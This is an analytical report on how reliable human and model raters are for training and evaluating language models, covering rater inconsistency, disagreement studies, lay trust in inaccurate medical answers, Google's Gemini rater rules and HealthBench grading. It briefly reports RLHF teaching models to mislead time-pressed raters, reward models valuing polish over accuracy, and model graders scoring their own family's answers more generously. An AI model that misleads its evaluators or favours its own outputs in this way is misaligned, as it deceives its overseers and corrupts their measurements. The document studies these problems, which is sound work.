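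Ghafouri and colleagues describe those 44 cases as scores from separate occasions, but many probably came from a single screen. After the first exchange in a PRISM conversation, raters saw two answers sampled from the same model, and two samples of a short, polite reply can easily match word for word. Several examples fit this explanation, including the prompt "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice". A person is unlikely to send that twice and get the same long reply. If so, these cases reflect noise in how people use the slider more than changes in their opinions over time. Kirk and colleagues had warned that the slider would add noise within each rater's scores.

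The 673 pairs from PluriHarms are repetitions of seven prompt pairs, each scored by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs contain one prompt that is more harmful than the other. One pair, for example, has a question about how a school records grades and a question about what personal details the school keeps about pupils. By the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results come from raters who scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. Only 31 come from raters who scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. One of those raters gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

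The other three prompt pairs are the best evidence in the paper, because the two prompts in each pair make the same request in different words. Across these pairs, 70.8% of scores stayed within 15 points, but 16.7% moved by more than 30. Such large shifts were rare for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5%) and more common for requests about reverse-engineering software (22.2%) and overriding a reactor's safety systems (24.2%), where one person scored the two prompts 100 and 0.

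Even here, the wording may matter. The first reactor prompt includes "ignoring alarms", while the second is about how to "maximize reactor power output" and suppress automatic shutdown. A rater who knows nothing about reactors might take the second for an engineering question, so part of the shift may come from missing knowledge. The researchers say they tried to call prompts equivalent only when the underlying request was the same. But they concede that a critic could treat any change of wording as meaningful, and that a single researcher made these judgments.

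They also argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and subject of the prompt. Smaller studies with true repeats suggest that consistency depends heavily on the question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat identical comparisons after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers used only "much better" choices to test models. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had raters judge how similar two answers were, then judge them again after a delay with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, depending on the kind of similarity. That is fairly consistent, but judging similarity depends less on a person's values than judging harm does.

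*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters failed to notice when researchers swapped their preferences. Reward models trained on the resulting unstable preferences showed no visible change in the standard metrics. Missing a swap suggests that the rater was only weakly committed to the original choice, but it doesn't prove that the choice was arbitrary, since the rater may just have forgotten it.

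### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result concerns what happens when a developer drops inconsistent raters. They report that removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, and raised mean ratings by about 13 points. The filter does not use the similar pairs, however. It uses a separate measure, for which three language models first sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy:

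$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme does. A ratio near 1 means knowing the theme doesn't help predict the rater's scores, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A careful rater might give five self-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of severity, and spread other scores just as widely, which gives a ratio of about 1. Another rater who gives all five 90, and scores other themes differently, gets a ratio of 0 and counts as more consistent. The measure favors raters who judge by topic, and filtering by it may remove those who pay more attention to the specific request in each prompt.

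The 13 points (13.19 before rounding) are the difference in average harm rating between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by about 6.6 points. The 18.6% is harder to trace, but it may combine two results from a simulation described in the appendix. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150. Both percentages would probably be lower on ordinary data, because Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a small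 shift can reverse the verdict.

The less consistent raters were more lenient, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency doesn't average out, because it pulls verdicts towards leniency. Some of this correlation may come from how inconsistency is measured, because a strict rater who scores everything in a serious theme near 100 has little room to vary.

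It also means that the filter removes lenient raters more often than strict ones, and some of those lenient raters may hold settled views. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predict who is inconsistent, so filtering shouldn't exclude any particular group. This answers only part of the objection, since a filter can remove a viewpoint without removing a demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues also concede that strict thresholds can discard valid opinions, and they recommend a closer look before excluding anyone. They leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Having raters score the same item twice would be a fairer test, because a rater with unusual but settled views would give the same score both times.

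### When raters disagree with each other

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreement between people, using individual raters' labels, which are usually combined, from two datasets. MultiPref has four raters for each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. Raters disagreed about the better answer on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference.

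To find out why, the researchers listed ten sources of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers coded 50 contested pairs from each dataset by source. A pair could have several sources, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
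| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements, broken output or other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

An underspecified request has more than one sensible reading. When a user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one answer described what such a server is like and the other displayed a command prompt. Answers can also differ in style, as when one used 356 words and another used 53 to address whether to give a gold or silver necklace. Zhang and colleagues found that underspecification or style contributed to over 75% of the disagreements they studied, and concluded that most disagreements reflect individual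 preferences rather than mistakes.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompts and answers, without asking the raters. Four raters who split over length may have stable preferences, or each may choose differently the next week. Real disagreement is most plausible where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, which happened in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

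Standard reward models treat many contested pairs almost as if raters had agreed. In one model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap between the two answers' rewards was 1.57 on new pairs where raters agreed, 1.34 on strongly contested pairs, 1.22 on contested pairs overall, and 0.86 on pairs that most raters called a tie. Combining the labels hides the disagreement, but training a Bradley-Terry model on every rater's choice didn't fix the problem. The model has to predict from the text alone that raters will disagree about a new pair, and it can't represent that separately because it gives each answer a single score.

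Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each answer's reward. During training, the difference between two answers follows a bell curve:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is larger when more raters call the pair a tie. A difference within half a point of zero counts as a tie. If the mean difference is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of raters prefer A and almost none prefer B. With the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, the pair is contested, and the model predicts that 60% prefer A and 23% prefer B.

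This model picked the preferred answer about as often as the ordinary Bradley-Terry model did (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref). The researchers then tested how well each could tell strongly contested pairs from agreed ones, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The new model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, while ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The new model is better at detecting disagreement, but still weak. One also can't tell from a wide spread whether people differ in taste or only some of them noticed a false statement.

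## Raters who cannot check the answers

Raters who can't check an answer still have to choose, and their choices are biased because they rely on the same cues, such as how fluent, thorough, confident or kind the answer sounds. These cues are somewhat informative, since people who know a subject often explain it better than people who don't. But a reward model can end up giving them more weight than accuracy, even if raters catch many of the errors.

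### How polish can earn more than truth

Suppose raters compare a right answer and a wrong answer to each of many medical questions. The right answer is more polished in 80% of pairs. When raters can check the facts, which is 40% of the time, they choose the right answer. Otherwise they choose the more polished one. Raters also accidentally record the opposite of their choice 5% of the time.

When the right answer is also the more polished one, it wins 95% of the time. When the wrong answer is more polished, the right one wins only 41% of the time ($0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.05$). Now suppose the reward model gives $a$ points for being right and $b$ points for polish. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two win rates into two equations:

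$$a + b = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94 \qquad\qquad a - b = \ln\frac{0.41}{0.59} \approx -0.36$$

The solution is $a \approx 1.29$ and $b \approx 1.65$, so polish adds more reward than correctness does. In this setup, that is true whenever raters can check the facts less than half the time.

About 16% of these labels are wrong, but they put the wrong answer ahead on a fifth of the pairs, which random errors at the same rate would not do.

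The example also assumes that the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it can detect only polish, it learns to give about 2 points for polish and none for correctness. On new labels from the same raters, this reward model would pick the recorded winner 88% of the time, while a judge who always chose the right answer would do so only 84% of the time. A developer who tests reward models on such labels would therefore prefer this model to one that always picked the medically correct answer.

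Training a policy against this reward makes the raters' job harder, because once every answer is equally polished, raters who can't check the facts can only guess. The right answer then wins 68% of new comparisons instead of 84%.

Omissions are even harder to catch because nothing in the text looks wrong. *Human gold standards are built, not given*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who followed it would apply too late. A rater who didn't know about the deadline would have no reason to fail the answer.

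Lack of time can do similar damage. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that RLHF made raters working under a time limit approve more wrong answers but did not make the model better at the tasks.

### Support that makes distress worse

An answer can do harm without containing anything false, and recognising the harm may take training too. In *When Support Escalates Distress*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied such harm in answers to people in emotional distress. They were concerned about co-rumination, a pattern known from friendships. It looks supportive but leaves people worse off, because the sympathetic talk dwells on what went wrong and intensifies their feelings about it.

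In the May 2026 version of the study, GPT-5.3 answered 3,000 Reddit posts, half by people venting and half by people seeking advice. It answered each post once as an ordinary assistant, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The researchers defined six qualities, each scored from 0 to 4. Three make up "regulation": acknowledging the person's feelings, offering another way to see the situation, and steadying the person's emotions. The other three make up "escalation": endorsing the person's reading of events, taking their side morally, and amplifying the emotion. If someone writes that a friend forgot their birthday, "that sounds painful" acknowledges a feeling, while "your friend clearly never cared about you" endorses a conclusion that may be false.

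GPT-5.3 scored all 9,000 answers. Two researchers with expertise in psychology scored 20 of the ordinary assistant's answers. The lay raters were 68 US adults with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited through the online platform Prolific. They scored 102 answers to 34 posts, and two people scored each answer. Chi and colleagues compared each group's average scores with GPT-5.3's, using a weighted form of Cohen's kappa in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one.

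| Agreement with GPT-5.3's scores | Regulation | Escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology researchers, ordinary assistant | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Lay raters, ordinary assistant | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Lay raters, therapist | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Lay raters, friend | 0.13 | 0.03 |

On the ordinary assistant's answers, lay raters agreed with GPT-5.3 about regulation roughly as closely as the psychology researchers did, but they agreed with it about escalation much less closely than the researchers did. Chi and colleagues conclude that lay raters can't reliably detect escalation without expert knowledge.

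That may well be true, but the evidence is weaker than the gap between 0.81 and 0.22 suggests. The study compares lay raters with experts through each group's agreement with GPT-5.3, which also wrote the answers. It gives no direct measure of agreement between lay raters and experts, or between the two experts, and it covers only twenty answers. Low agreement also doesn't mean that lay raters overlooked escalation. Chi and colleagues report that GPT-5.3 found less of it than the lay raters did, so the two may have seen it in different answers.

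The lay raters' regulation scores for the friend's answers averaged 0.85 below GPT-5.3's, so a friendly tone seems to have raised the model's scores more than the lay raters'.

The lay raters also scored how much they would want to receive each reply and how helpful it would be, which is closer to a preference label. Average scores for the three personas were low, between 0.97 and 1.32 out of 4, and did not differ significantly. But GPT-5.3 scored the friend's answers to venting posts as about 1.4 points more escalating than the therapist's, on a scale that apparently runs from 0 to 12. If that difference is real, a reward model trained on these preferences would learn little penalty for escalation, but no reward for it either.

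Chi and colleagues see the same result as good news, because it suggests that developers can ask a model to respond like a therapist without putting users off. But the study used only 34 posts, so it could easily have missed a modest preference in either direction, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that the personas are equally popular.

### Trust in inaccurate medical advice

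Lay people's mistakes are easier to identify on medical facts than on emotional support, because medical facts are easier to grade. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, with "yes", "maybe" or "no". By their combined verdicts, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low. GPT-3 is out of date, so those percentages don't describe current models, but the study also recorded how lay people responded to the errors.

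The researchers picked 30 answers of each kind and 30 answers by HealthTap doctors. In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who or what had written them. The last three rows of the table use a scale from 1 to 5.

| | High-accuracy GPT-3 answers | Low-accuracy GPT-3 answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share rated valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
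| Completeness and satisfaction | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The lay ratings weakly reflect accuracy. The more accurate GPT-3 answers scored higher on every row, but if the trust ratings follow bell curves, a random rating of a high-accuracy answer is higher than one of a low-accuracy answer only about 56% of the time. In a reward model, a 56% majority produces a reward gap of about 0.24 points, compared with 2.2 for a 90% majority. A random rating of a low-accuracy GPT-3 answer is higher than one of a doctor's answer about 55% of the time, so accuracy affected lay trust about as much as whatever made GPT-3's answers more appealing than the doctors'.

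This conversion is rough because nobody in the experiment chose between two answers and the three groups of answers came from different questions. Shekar and colleagues report significant differences only between the high-accuracy answers and the doctors' answers. They stress that the low-accuracy answers did as well as the doctors', but the experiment was too small to show that the two were equal.

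Participants found GPT-3's answers easier to understand than the doctors', with average ratings of 4.58 and 4.48 for the two groups of GPT-3 answers and 3.97 for the doctors'. Some of the doctors' answers read like hurried notes, with misspellings and missing words. Length doesn't explain the appeal of GPT-3's answers, because all three groups of answers averaged between 40 and 47 words. They also didn't differ significantly in emotional tone or in a standard readability score.

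A lay reader can miss a medical error when the answer sounds suitably cautious. For example, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. A doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but that there was no guarantee, and nothing in it would alert a reader who didn't already know the condition.

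### Experts and the source of an answer

Shekar and colleagues also tested whether physicians respond to cues other than accuracy. Three of the original four physicians rated the doctors' answers as well. They knew which answers came from GPT-3, and they scored those much lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference on any of the three measures.

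This complicates the main result. If the original physicians were prejudiced against GPT-3, some of its answers may have ended up in the low-accuracy group because of their source. The grouping was also strict, since an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" counted as low accuracy. Lay people who trusted such an answer weren't necessarily making a mistake.

Lay people also respond to the source. In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The label "doctor" increased trust in the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers but not in the low-accuracy ones. Hiding the source from all raters is a simple precaution that would prevent prejudice about the source from influencing their labels, although real disagreements between physicians would remain.

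### Less consistent results elsewhere

Other studies give a more favourable picture of lay judgment. In *But it sounded confident*, people evaluated a chatbot's advice about symptoms and often recognised when it was inaccurate. Accuracy affected their trust more than anything else the researchers tested. Whether the tone was confident or tentative made little difference, but participants tended to perceive the chatbot as confident in both versions, so the experiment can't show whether seeming less confident would have reduced trust. People who thought their health literacy was low trusted the advice slightly more, as one would expect if knowledge helps people catch errors.

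Lay raters' accuracy probably depends on the kind of error. Most adults would object to advice to ignore crushing chest pain, but few could spot a wrong drug dose. Lay raters may therefore look more competent on a set of comparisons with mostly obvious errors than on one with subtle errors.

More capable models also make fewer obvious errors. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style questions. The physicians flagged almost no hallucinations. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete were harder for lay people to understand. Lay people put more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians rated as more accurate. With so few raters and several correlations, either result could be a fluke. But the ChatGPT result suggests one way that lay preferences could hurt accuracy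 even when no answer is badly wrong, since rewarding readability may favour leaving out necessary detail.

Raters often have good reason to prefer longer answers. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, AI answers tend to be longer than physicians', and people often judged them more complete, informative or helpful. Clinicians who checked the answers found occasional inaccuracies but generally no major harmful errors. But a reward model learns from labels that don't record whether the rater valued the extra information or was only impressed by the length.

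None of these studies trained a reward model. Chi and colleagues came closest to measuring preferences, by asking which replies people would want. The medical studies mostly measured trust, perceived validity or ease of understanding, and compared these with the accuracy of the advice. The studies as a group make it plausible that lay labels would teach a reward model to undervalue accuracy, but they don't show the size of the effect. To measure it, researchers would need to have lay and specialist raters label the same answers, then train a reward model on each set of labels.

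### Google's instruction to Gemini raters

Some developers have nonetheless asked raters to judge answers outside their field. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported on internal guidance for contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company that Hitachi owns. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarises the report and adds Google's response.

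Under the old rule, raters were supposed to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". The new rule barred them from skipping prompts that needed specialised knowledge, so they had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they had no knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping "was to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

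Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, which doesn't require knowledge of the subject. It said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson said the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would assess only the parts they understood.

Google's position has some merit. Skipping a task improves accuracy only if a better-qualified rater picks it up, and a person who knows no chemistry can still report that a table is unreadable. The note could also be valuable if Google used it to set aside those raters' views on content. But Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* lists truthfulness among the qualities the contractors assessed. If a rater who understands half an answer scores its truthfulness and nobody reads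 the note, that score can't be distinguished from the others.

The statement about algorithms doesn't rule out every effect of the ratings on Gemini. If Google doesn't train Gemini on these ratings, they can't distort a reward model in the way described above. But a company that tests two versions of a model and releases the one with better ratings is still optimising for the ratings, though much more weakly than reinforcement learning would. Google also has about 16,000 contractors who score search results, and *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) describes their scores as data for both testing and training the rankings. Search is a different product, so this doesn't settle how Google uses the Gemini ratings.

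Google doesn't appear to have announced a return to the old rule. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that raters without special expertise were still checking answers on subjects such as astrophysics and medicine. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* relays one rater's account of feeling pressure to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google again said that the ratings don't directly affect its models.

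Similar complaints come from workers elsewhere in the industry. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers, 87% of whom said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time said it was often too short to do the work accurately. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and respondents may have been unusually dissatisfied, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general.

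No one has published a measurement of how the rule change affected Gemini. Comparing the model's accuracy before and after December 2024 wouldn't isolate the effect, because Google changed much else about Gemini in the same period. A better test would be to have specialists regrade a sample of the answers that contractors had marked as outside their knowledge, then check whether the specialists' scores would have changed Google's decisions.

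## HealthBench: physicians grading medical answers

Physicians can check medical facts that lay raters can't, so hiring them should fill many of the gaps in knowledge, but they may still disagree with one another. HealthBench, a medical test for language models that OpenAI released in May 2025, shows in unusual detail how often they disagree. OpenAI built it to evaluate models rather than to train them, but also published tens of thousands of judgments by individual physicians.

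### Criteria and points

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries and produced 5,000 conversations through synthetic generation and adversarial testing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians came from 26 specialties, and HLTH (2025) reports that they wrote 48,562 criteria. Each conversation ends with a message from a member of the public or a clinician, and the model being tested writes the reply.

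Every conversation has its own rubric, with criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The study used 3,611 of the conversations to test Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Among these conversations, the median rubric had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described something to avoid.

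Most criteria apply to a single conversation. Another 34, the consensus criteria, recur across many conversations and cover general points, such as whether an answer refers the person to care appropriately. The grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. It reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets that criterion. The score for the answer is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of points for all positive criteria}}$$

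and a model's overall score is the average across conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a two-year-old, and the rubric has three criteria:

- +8 for listing the warning signs that call for urgent care
- +5 for asking how much the child weighs
- −6 for recommending a dose without knowing the child's weight

The answer lists the warning signs but omits any question about weight. It adds that most children of that age take 5 ml, but that the parent should check the label. One physician counts this as recommending a dose, so the answer scores $(8-6)/13 = 2/13$, or 0.15. Another considers it general information because it refers the parent to the label, so the answer scores $8/13$, or 0.62. The two physicians agree on every medical fact and on two of the three criteria. A typical rubric has more criteria, so one verdict usually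 affects the score less, but a heavily weighted criterion can still change it substantially.

Low scores often come from omissions rather than errors. In Agnoli and colleagues' test, Google's AI Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% on accuracy and only 21.6% on completeness. An answer loses points for an error only if a physician anticipated it and wrote a criterion for it.

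### Faulty criteria and newer versions

Some of the criteria are wrong. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for use in Japan, with physicians checking each one. More than a third of the problems corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. One rubric gave 7 points for stopping a medication and also deducted 10 for it, apparently because several physicians had contributed criteria that nobody reconciled. Another deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Such faults may be rare, since medical fixes affected only about 20 of the 1,022 criteria, but a grader that applied the rubrics perfectly would still reproduce them.

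Other criteria are correct only in certain countries. A conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, had a 9-point criterion for telling the user to call an ambulance on a Brazilian emergency number. When the rubric was only translated into Japanese, none of 54 model answers earned those points. When the criterion named Japan's emergency number (119) instead, 48 of the same 54 answers earned them.

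OpenAI released a second test, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It covers three kinds of work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: consulting on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. The abstract of *HealthBench Professional* describes rubrics that three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated over three phases. This process should catch contradictions like the one about stopping a medication. The finished rubric therefore gives one agreed position, even where the physicians initially disagreed widely.

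OpenAI says that GPT-5.4 beat physicians on this test even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. In June 2026, OpenAI also said that its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performed about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations, according to Southern's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (2026). In both cases OpenAI tested its own models with evaluations it designed, so the reliability of its rubrics and graders matters beyond research.

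### Where the physicians split

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (February 2026), Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of the judgments, from 186 physicians. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and one of the 34 consensus criteria. Of these cases, 94% had exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Two physicians judging the same case therefore agreed about 78% of the time. But 77% of all judgments were "met", so two physicians guessing at random in those proportions would agree 65% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.37. When one physician found that an answer failed a criterion, a second physician agreed only about half the time.

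To see where the differences come from, Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the labels into three parts.

| Source | Share of variance | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians pass more answers than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything that neither of these explains |

The small share for physicians means few of them are consistently strict or lenient. Two physicians could still each pass 77% of answers overall and disagree on many individual cases. Screening out unusual raters would barely reduce disagreement, since removing the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

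Differences between criteria explained 15.8% of the variance in whether physicians passed an answer, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether they disagreed, depending on the method. So rewriting a few bad criteria wouldn't remove most of the disagreements.

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remainder as noise, made up of physicians' differing reactions to particular cases and chance variation in their judgments. This overstates the disagreement because their model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes differences that physicians agree on, such as one answer including a warning that another leaves out. A rough correction uses the fact that, with yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the chance that two physicians disagree. A 22% chance gives a variance of 0.11, which is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for physicians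 leaves roughly 58 of the 81.8 points as case-by-case disagreement, which is still by far the largest component. The other 23 or so points reflect answers that physicians agreed were better or worse.

No physician judged the same case twice, so we don't know how much of the disagreement comes from slips. Borgohain and Mariathas point to a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent when grading chatbot answers, many of their disagreements are slips rather than settled differences of opinion.

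### Missing context and medical uncertainty

For part of the data, 8,526 cases, Borgohain and Mariathas could compare splits with tags from a separate process in which physicians agreed on the kind of uncertainty in each conversation.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases that split | Odds of a split, relative to none (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
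| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds are the chance of a split divided by the chance of no split, so they rise from 0.15 to 0.39 while the rate of splits roughly doubles. Missing context would do this because physicians may assume different patients. If someone asks only whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain, one physician may picture a healthy adult and pass an answer that says yes, while another may picture an older patient with kidney disease and fail it.

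Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect on physician disagreement, though the interval doesn't rule out a modest one. The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not choosing a treatment, and two doctors with opposite views on a treatment can still agree that an answer described the evidence as mixed.

The tags explain 3.4% of the variation in which cases split, and Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most of the disagreement would remain even if the conversations were better written. That figure understates the potential gain. Conversations with missing context or unclear wording make up 40% of this sample. If filling the gaps lowered their split rate to that of the other conversations, the overall rate would fall from 19% to 13%, removing nearly a third of the splits. This assumes that the gaps cause the splits, which the comparison can't establish. Physicians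 may have judged those conversations on different criteria, such as whether the answer asked for the missing details, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the possibility that such criteria are harder to apply.

Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether physicians disagreed less when they graded within their own specialty, and found no effect. But the test was weak because HealthBench doesn't disclose each physician's specialty. The researchers inferred it from the cases the physician graded, after a language model had sorted the conversations by specialty. On average, the inferred specialty matched only about 42% of a physician's cases, so many physicians were probably mislabeled, which would hide a real benefit.

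The researchers also could not predict from the text when physicians would disagree. Their best model, which used simple features such as word counts, scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Models that used numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing. A developer who wanted to send only the contested cases to extra physicians would have trouble finding them in advance.

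### What a matching grader proves

OpenAI relies on GPT-4.1 as a grader because it agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. The measure is macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met", one computes

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{cases where both gave this verdict}}{\text{times the grader gave it} + \text{times the physician gave it}}$$

and then averages the two results. A grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with 77% of the HealthBench labels, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44, because it never finds a failure. For this reason *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that borrows the method, describes the measure as less sensitive than raw agreement to lopsided labels.

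GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against physicians in OpenAI's own check. Agnoli and colleagues replicated the result on a random sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples, where GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians and physicians scored 0.681 against each other. By this measure, GPT-4.1 grades no worse than another physician would.

Agreeing with physicians as often as another physician does isn't a high standard, though. When two physicians split, any verdict matches one of them, so the grader automatically gets half credit. Suppose it agrees with the average physician 78% of the time, as another physician would. In 100 cases, the physicians split on about 22, which contribute 11 matches. The other 67 matches must come from the 78 cases on which both physicians agreed. The grader therefore contradicts both physicians in about 11 of those 78 cases, or one in seven. It may be right in some of them,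 since the physicians may have agreed by luck or shared a mistake. The data can't show which ones, because the physicians' verdicts are the only standard. Macro-F1 also doesn't show whether the grader's errors are random or systematic.

A grader can also look better than physicians when it isn't, if the two are scored against different references. Hisada and colleagues tested nine grader setups on their Japanese cases. The best reached a macro-F1 of 0.851, compared with 0.756 for two individual physicians. But they scored the graders against final verdicts that a group had settled after discussing disagreements, and scored the physicians only against each other. Settled verdicts contain fewer mistakes, so anyone would match them more closely than they would match one physician's verdicts.

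Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. They took questions from flashcards that German medical students use, had five language models answer them, and asked ten physicians to mark each answer correct or incorrect. On the 200 questions that all ten marked, pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.612. A single physician compared with the majority of the other nine had a kappa of 0.709. The best model grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority. This is fairly compared with 0.709, since both figures measure one rater against a majority, and the model did slightly worse, by less than the margin of error. Comparing it with 0.612 would make the model appear to beat physicians.

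The German study also found two patterns that an agreement score doesn't show. Four of the five models that graded their own answers did so more generously than models from other families, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. This is a reason for caution when OpenAI's grader scores OpenAI's models, although HealthBench's narrow criteria may leave less room for favouritism than a general verdict of "correct" does. Physicians also declined to judge answers they lacked the expertise for, at a median rate that rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest, while the two best graders, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never declined.

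Model graders aren't fully consistent with themselves, either. When Hisada and colleagues had their main grader judge the same answers against the same criteria twice, 7.3% of its verdicts changed.

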